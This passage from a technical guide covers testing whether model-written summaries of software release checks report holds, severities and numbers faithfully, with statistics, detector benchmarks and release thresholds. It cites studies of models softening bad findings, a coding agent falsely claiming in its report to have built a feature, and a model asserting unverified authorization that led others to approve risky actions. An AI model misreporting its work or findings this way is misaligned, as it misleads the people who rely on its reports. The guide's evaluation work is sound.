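Zahraei and colleagues used this test for their agreement gap. Even for the model with the smallest gap, the informative pairs split 70 to 35 (p ≈ 0.0009). They had 940 pairs per model, and a smaller test can easily miss a gap of that size. With five informative pairs, even a 5 to 0 split gives p = 0.06, so a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the summaries treat good and bad news alike.

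If the team writes several summaries per record, it can't treat them as separate pairs in McNemar's test. It can instead average the results within each pair and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole pairs. Ghafouri similarly resampled the tasks 10,000 times, keeping all runs of a task together.

### Validating the reader

If the reader misunderstands a summary, the team will wrongly blame the summarizing model. People should therefore fill in the same form for a random sample of summaries, also without seeing the records, and the team should compare their answers with the reader's.

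Annotators should label each field separately. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that a person's label for a whole summary does not reliably show whether each sentence is faithful. Some wordings are neither clearly faithful nor clearly unfaithful, and *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) gives annotators the label "ambiguous" for them. In the release pipeline, if annotators find the summary's wording of a verdict ambiguous, that is a fault in the summary, however the reader interpreted it.

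How well judges agree depends on the question. Zahraei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.95 when their judging model only sorted summaries into faithful and unfaithful, and 0.87 when it chose among eight kinds of behaviour. Certainty is much harder to judge. When 129 people compared the certainty of texts for Belem and colleagues, they agreed only weakly with one another (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The judging model matched the group's average better than a typical participant did, which is probably the most a team can expect from any judge of certainty.

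An overall accuracy figure can hide a type of error that the reader often misses. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector of false figures with human labels on 50 samples. The detector missed 1.1% of overt errors but 46.6% of errors in a figure's absolute size. The sample is small, but a reader with this weakness could pass a general check and still confuse 3 findings with 30.

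The human labels also allow a correction. Suppose the reader recognises a share d of the softened summaries and wrongly marks a share f of the faithful ones as softened:

true softening rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

With d = 0.90 and f = 0.02, an observed rate of 12% is corrected to 11.4%, but an observed rate of 3% is corrected to 1.1%, and about two thirds of the reported errors are the reader's own mistakes. As the summaries improve, a larger share of the reported errors will be false, so a person should check each one before the team changes the prompt in response. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), 235 of the 606 problems that the verifier flagged were its own mistakes.

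Once the team has validated a reader, it should keep using the same one. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 samples of model reasoning, and the classifiers rated 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of the samples faithful. A team that switched readers between two versions of its pipeline could mistake a difference between the readers for an improvement in the pipeline.

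### Why a judge from the same model family is a weak test

A model may favour text that resembles its own, but the bigger problem is probably that a related model may share the writer's misreadings. This problem also affects read-back.

The evidence for favouritism is mixed. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) used a GPT-based judge on answers written by GPT models, and were concerned enough about favouritism to have Claude models set the expected scores for the judge. Ghafouri found an apparent preference for agents from a judge's own family, but it disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of error.

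The evidence that models share errors is stronger, even across model families. Ghafouri's six judges came from three families, but combining them raised Δ only from 0.81, the best single score, to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors. Choosing a reader from another company is therefore sensible, but the human labels are still necessary. For verdicts and counts, a program with a list of permitted expressions is a better second reader than another model.

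### How well general detectors catch these errors

A team could skip the form and use a general faithfulness detector, which compares a text with its source and returns a score or a list of problems. Recent tests suggest that such detectors catch reversed statements fairly well but changed numbers less reliably.

Khairy and colleagues planted one error in each of 239 correct answers about meetings and had GPT-5.2 score the results. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on real work reports written by coding agents. They first asked it in general terms to find unfaithful claims, then used it in a detector built around the error types they had found earlier.

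| Detector | Error | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (Khairy and colleagues) | Reversed claim | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (Khairy and colleagues) | Changed number | 78.6% |
| Majority of six open models (Ghafouri) | Missing action reported as done | 90% |
| Majority of six open models (Ghafouri) | Misreported value | 35% |
| Rule-based checker (Ghafouri) | Misreported value | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra, general request (Yang and colleagues) | Any unfaithful claim | 59.7% |
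| GPT-6 Astra, guided by error types (Yang and colleagues) | Any unfaithful claim | 87.0% |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and models differ. But Khairy and colleagues also found changed numbers harder to catch than reversals. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a survey of the field, lists shifted quantities among the unsolved problems but credits existing detectors with catching flipped negations. Many of the changed numbers that GPT-5.2 missed differed from the original by a single digit in an otherwise correct answer. It gave every answer it missed a 4 out of 5, just above the cut-off, so the results depend heavily on where the cut-off is set. A stricter one would catch more errors but raise more false alarms, which this test couldn't measure because it used only answers that had scored at least 4 before the change.

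With GPT-6 Astra, the guided detector caught far more problems than the detector given a general request, and a larger share of its alarms was right (91% compared with 79%). In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the list loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. The detector given the general request found nothing wrong. The prompt for a detector that examines check records should likewise ask about the verdict, the severity and each of the other fields by name.

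In *Time to REFLECT*, no judge got more than 55% right overall on any of the three kinds of error, and the best judge got 47.5% on final reports. But *Time to REFLECT* counted a judge as right only if it scored the clean version strictly higher, so ties counted as failures. The figures are evidence against using a coarse overall score to find one changed fact, but they don't mean that the judges did no better than guessing.

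Detectors can also raise false alarms over negations that don't change a sentence's meaning. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six detectors on such rewrites in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*. UniEval failed to handle them on all three datasets. MiniCheck, otherwise among the most stable, also struggled, especially with legal texts. A detector with this weakness might give too low a score to "the release may not ship" as a summary of a verdict to hold the release.

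Omissions are also hard to detect. Ghafouri cites research in which judges of AI-written clinical notes were close to chance at noticing missing content, and *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) found removed content harder to detect than other errors. A form with "not stated" as an answer avoids the problem, because it has a question about each fact whether or not the summary mentions it.

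A detector may recognise that a text contains an error but fail to locate it. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), models recognised between 77% and 88% of the altered texts, but their score for marking the faulty passage fell as low as 39.5%. Without knowing which passage is wrong, a team can't classify the error as softening or inflation.

None of these tests changed a severity level in the summary of a check, so a team has to measure that with its own pairs. The closest evidence is the cardiology study, which shows that similar errors occur. Of its 59 confirmed errors, 23.7% concerned the strength or logic of a recommendation and 42.4% concerned numerical thresholds.

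Rules and models also miss different errors. Ghafouri's rule-based checker caught none of the wrong medical codes, while the majority of judges caught all of them, but the checker was twice as good at catching misreported values. Together they caught 97% of all errors, compared with 71% for the checker and 87% for the judges. For summaries, this favours using code to check the verdict and the numbers, and a model to check hedges and tone. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) provides questions for the model, such as whether a summary drops words like "may" or "suggests" and so overstates a conclusion. The reader answering these questions needs the record, so a different reader should fill in the form.

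### Testing what readers do

A summary can contain every required fact and still lead to the wrong decision. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested a chain of models in which the first proposes an action and claims, without verification, that someone has authorized it. Other models summarize and shorten the message, and the last one approves or refuses the action. With a better summarizer, the wording about verification survived 98% of the time instead of 59%, but the last model still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. It approved only 0% to 4% when it saw the original "unverified" label.

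One possible reason is that the caveat is separated from the claim it qualifies. One output includes the claim that the action "is authorized and within policy", but the caveat that verification is not available appears in a separate sentence. This summary would pass a form that checks whether verification is mentioned.

The readers in Hu's study were language models, most of them small, and a release manager may read more carefully. The company can find out with a simple experiment:

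1. Recruit people who make release decisions, and don't reveal which fields are under test.
2. Show each person a mixture of summaries of failing and passing records, but never both halves of a pair.
3. Ask what they would do next: ship, hold, or open the check record.
4. Compare the answers with the action that the company's rule requires.
5. Give the fixed template, with no text from a model, to a second group.

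The second group, which reads the template, is necessary because some people would ship a held release no matter what they read. If 14 of 100 readers ship it after reading the summary and 4 of 100 after reading the template, the summary's wording raises the rate by about 10 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 18.

The passing records show whether a summary merely frightens people. One of Hu's models approved no risky actions when the "unverified" label was intact, but it also refused every safe one. Opening the check record is a safe response to an unclear summary, but if readers do it every time, the summary saves them no work.

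Between experiments with people, a team can also use language models as stand-in readers, though the result may depend on the model. With the "unverified" label clearly visible, Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the risky actions in Hu's study, while Mistral-7B approved all of them. The team should first check that the model makes roughly the same decisions as its own staff.

### Release thresholds by severity

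A single limit for all errors would be too strict for trivial findings or too lax for serious ones. The limits below are suggestions for a company in which a missed high-severity flaw is by far the most expensive error. They apply to the true error rate, at 95% confidence, so the rate measured in the test has to be lower than the limit. A limit of 1% requires 300 summaries without an error, by the zero-miss bound from the audit of cleared alarms.

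| Error | Limit on the true rate | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hold missing or reported as a pass | 0.3% | 0 of 1,000 |
| High or critical finding softened or omitted | 1% | 0 of 300 |
| Unread files or missing checks not mentioned | 1% | 0 of 300 |
| Medium finding softened or omitted | 3% | At most 3 of 300 |
| Pass reported as a hold | 3% | At most 3 of 300 |
| Any finding inflated | 5% | At most 8 of 300 |

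Each summary should come from a different record. The model in the worked example softened 24 of 200 summaries, and it would fail no matter which severities it had softened.

If code writes the verdict and the serious findings, the first two rows of the form are easy to pass, because the reader will find the right answers in the code's output. Those answers could hide a later paragraph that contradicts the hold. The team should therefore run the form a second time on the model's text alone. In that run, "not stated" is an acceptable answer for the verdict, but "pass" on a held release isn't.

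When a pipeline fails, the team can move the field that failed from the model's text into the part that code writes, then test again without waiting for a better model.

### When to repeat the test

The results apply only to the combination of model, prompt, rules and output format that the team tested. Changing any of these can change the results. An unannounced update from the provider can too, so the team should fix the model's version where it can.

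The effect of a change is hard to predict. For most of the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested, removing a general instruction to be helpful changed the agreement gap by no more than five points. But when DeepSeek-V3 reasoned before summarizing, the same change cut the share of faithful summaries from 71.6% to 60.0% for documents it disagreed with. Jeffries showed, by rewording tool outputs, that the format of a check's output matters at least as much. A new rule may introduce severities or phrases that no test record contains, so it needs new test pairs as well as a rerun.

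If the team runs the old and new versions on the same records, it can use McNemar's test again, this time on the records that only one version summarizes correctly. The team should also store the summaries so that it can score the old ones again if it has to replace the reader.

Some records should stay hidden from whoever adjusts the prompt. Khairy and colleagues refined their judge on one set of meetings and tested it on another. Its combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.91 to 0.83, mostly because it missed more errors. A prompt tuned until it passes the known records will probably also do worse on new ones.

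The hidden records should be a random sample, since only a random sample can support the thresholds. The team can also search for difficult cases. Khairy and colleagues found failures in 7.1% of questions when a model chose each new question based on earlier results, compared with 2.9% when it didn't. Such a search overstates the ordinary error rate, but it shows the team which records to add to the next test.
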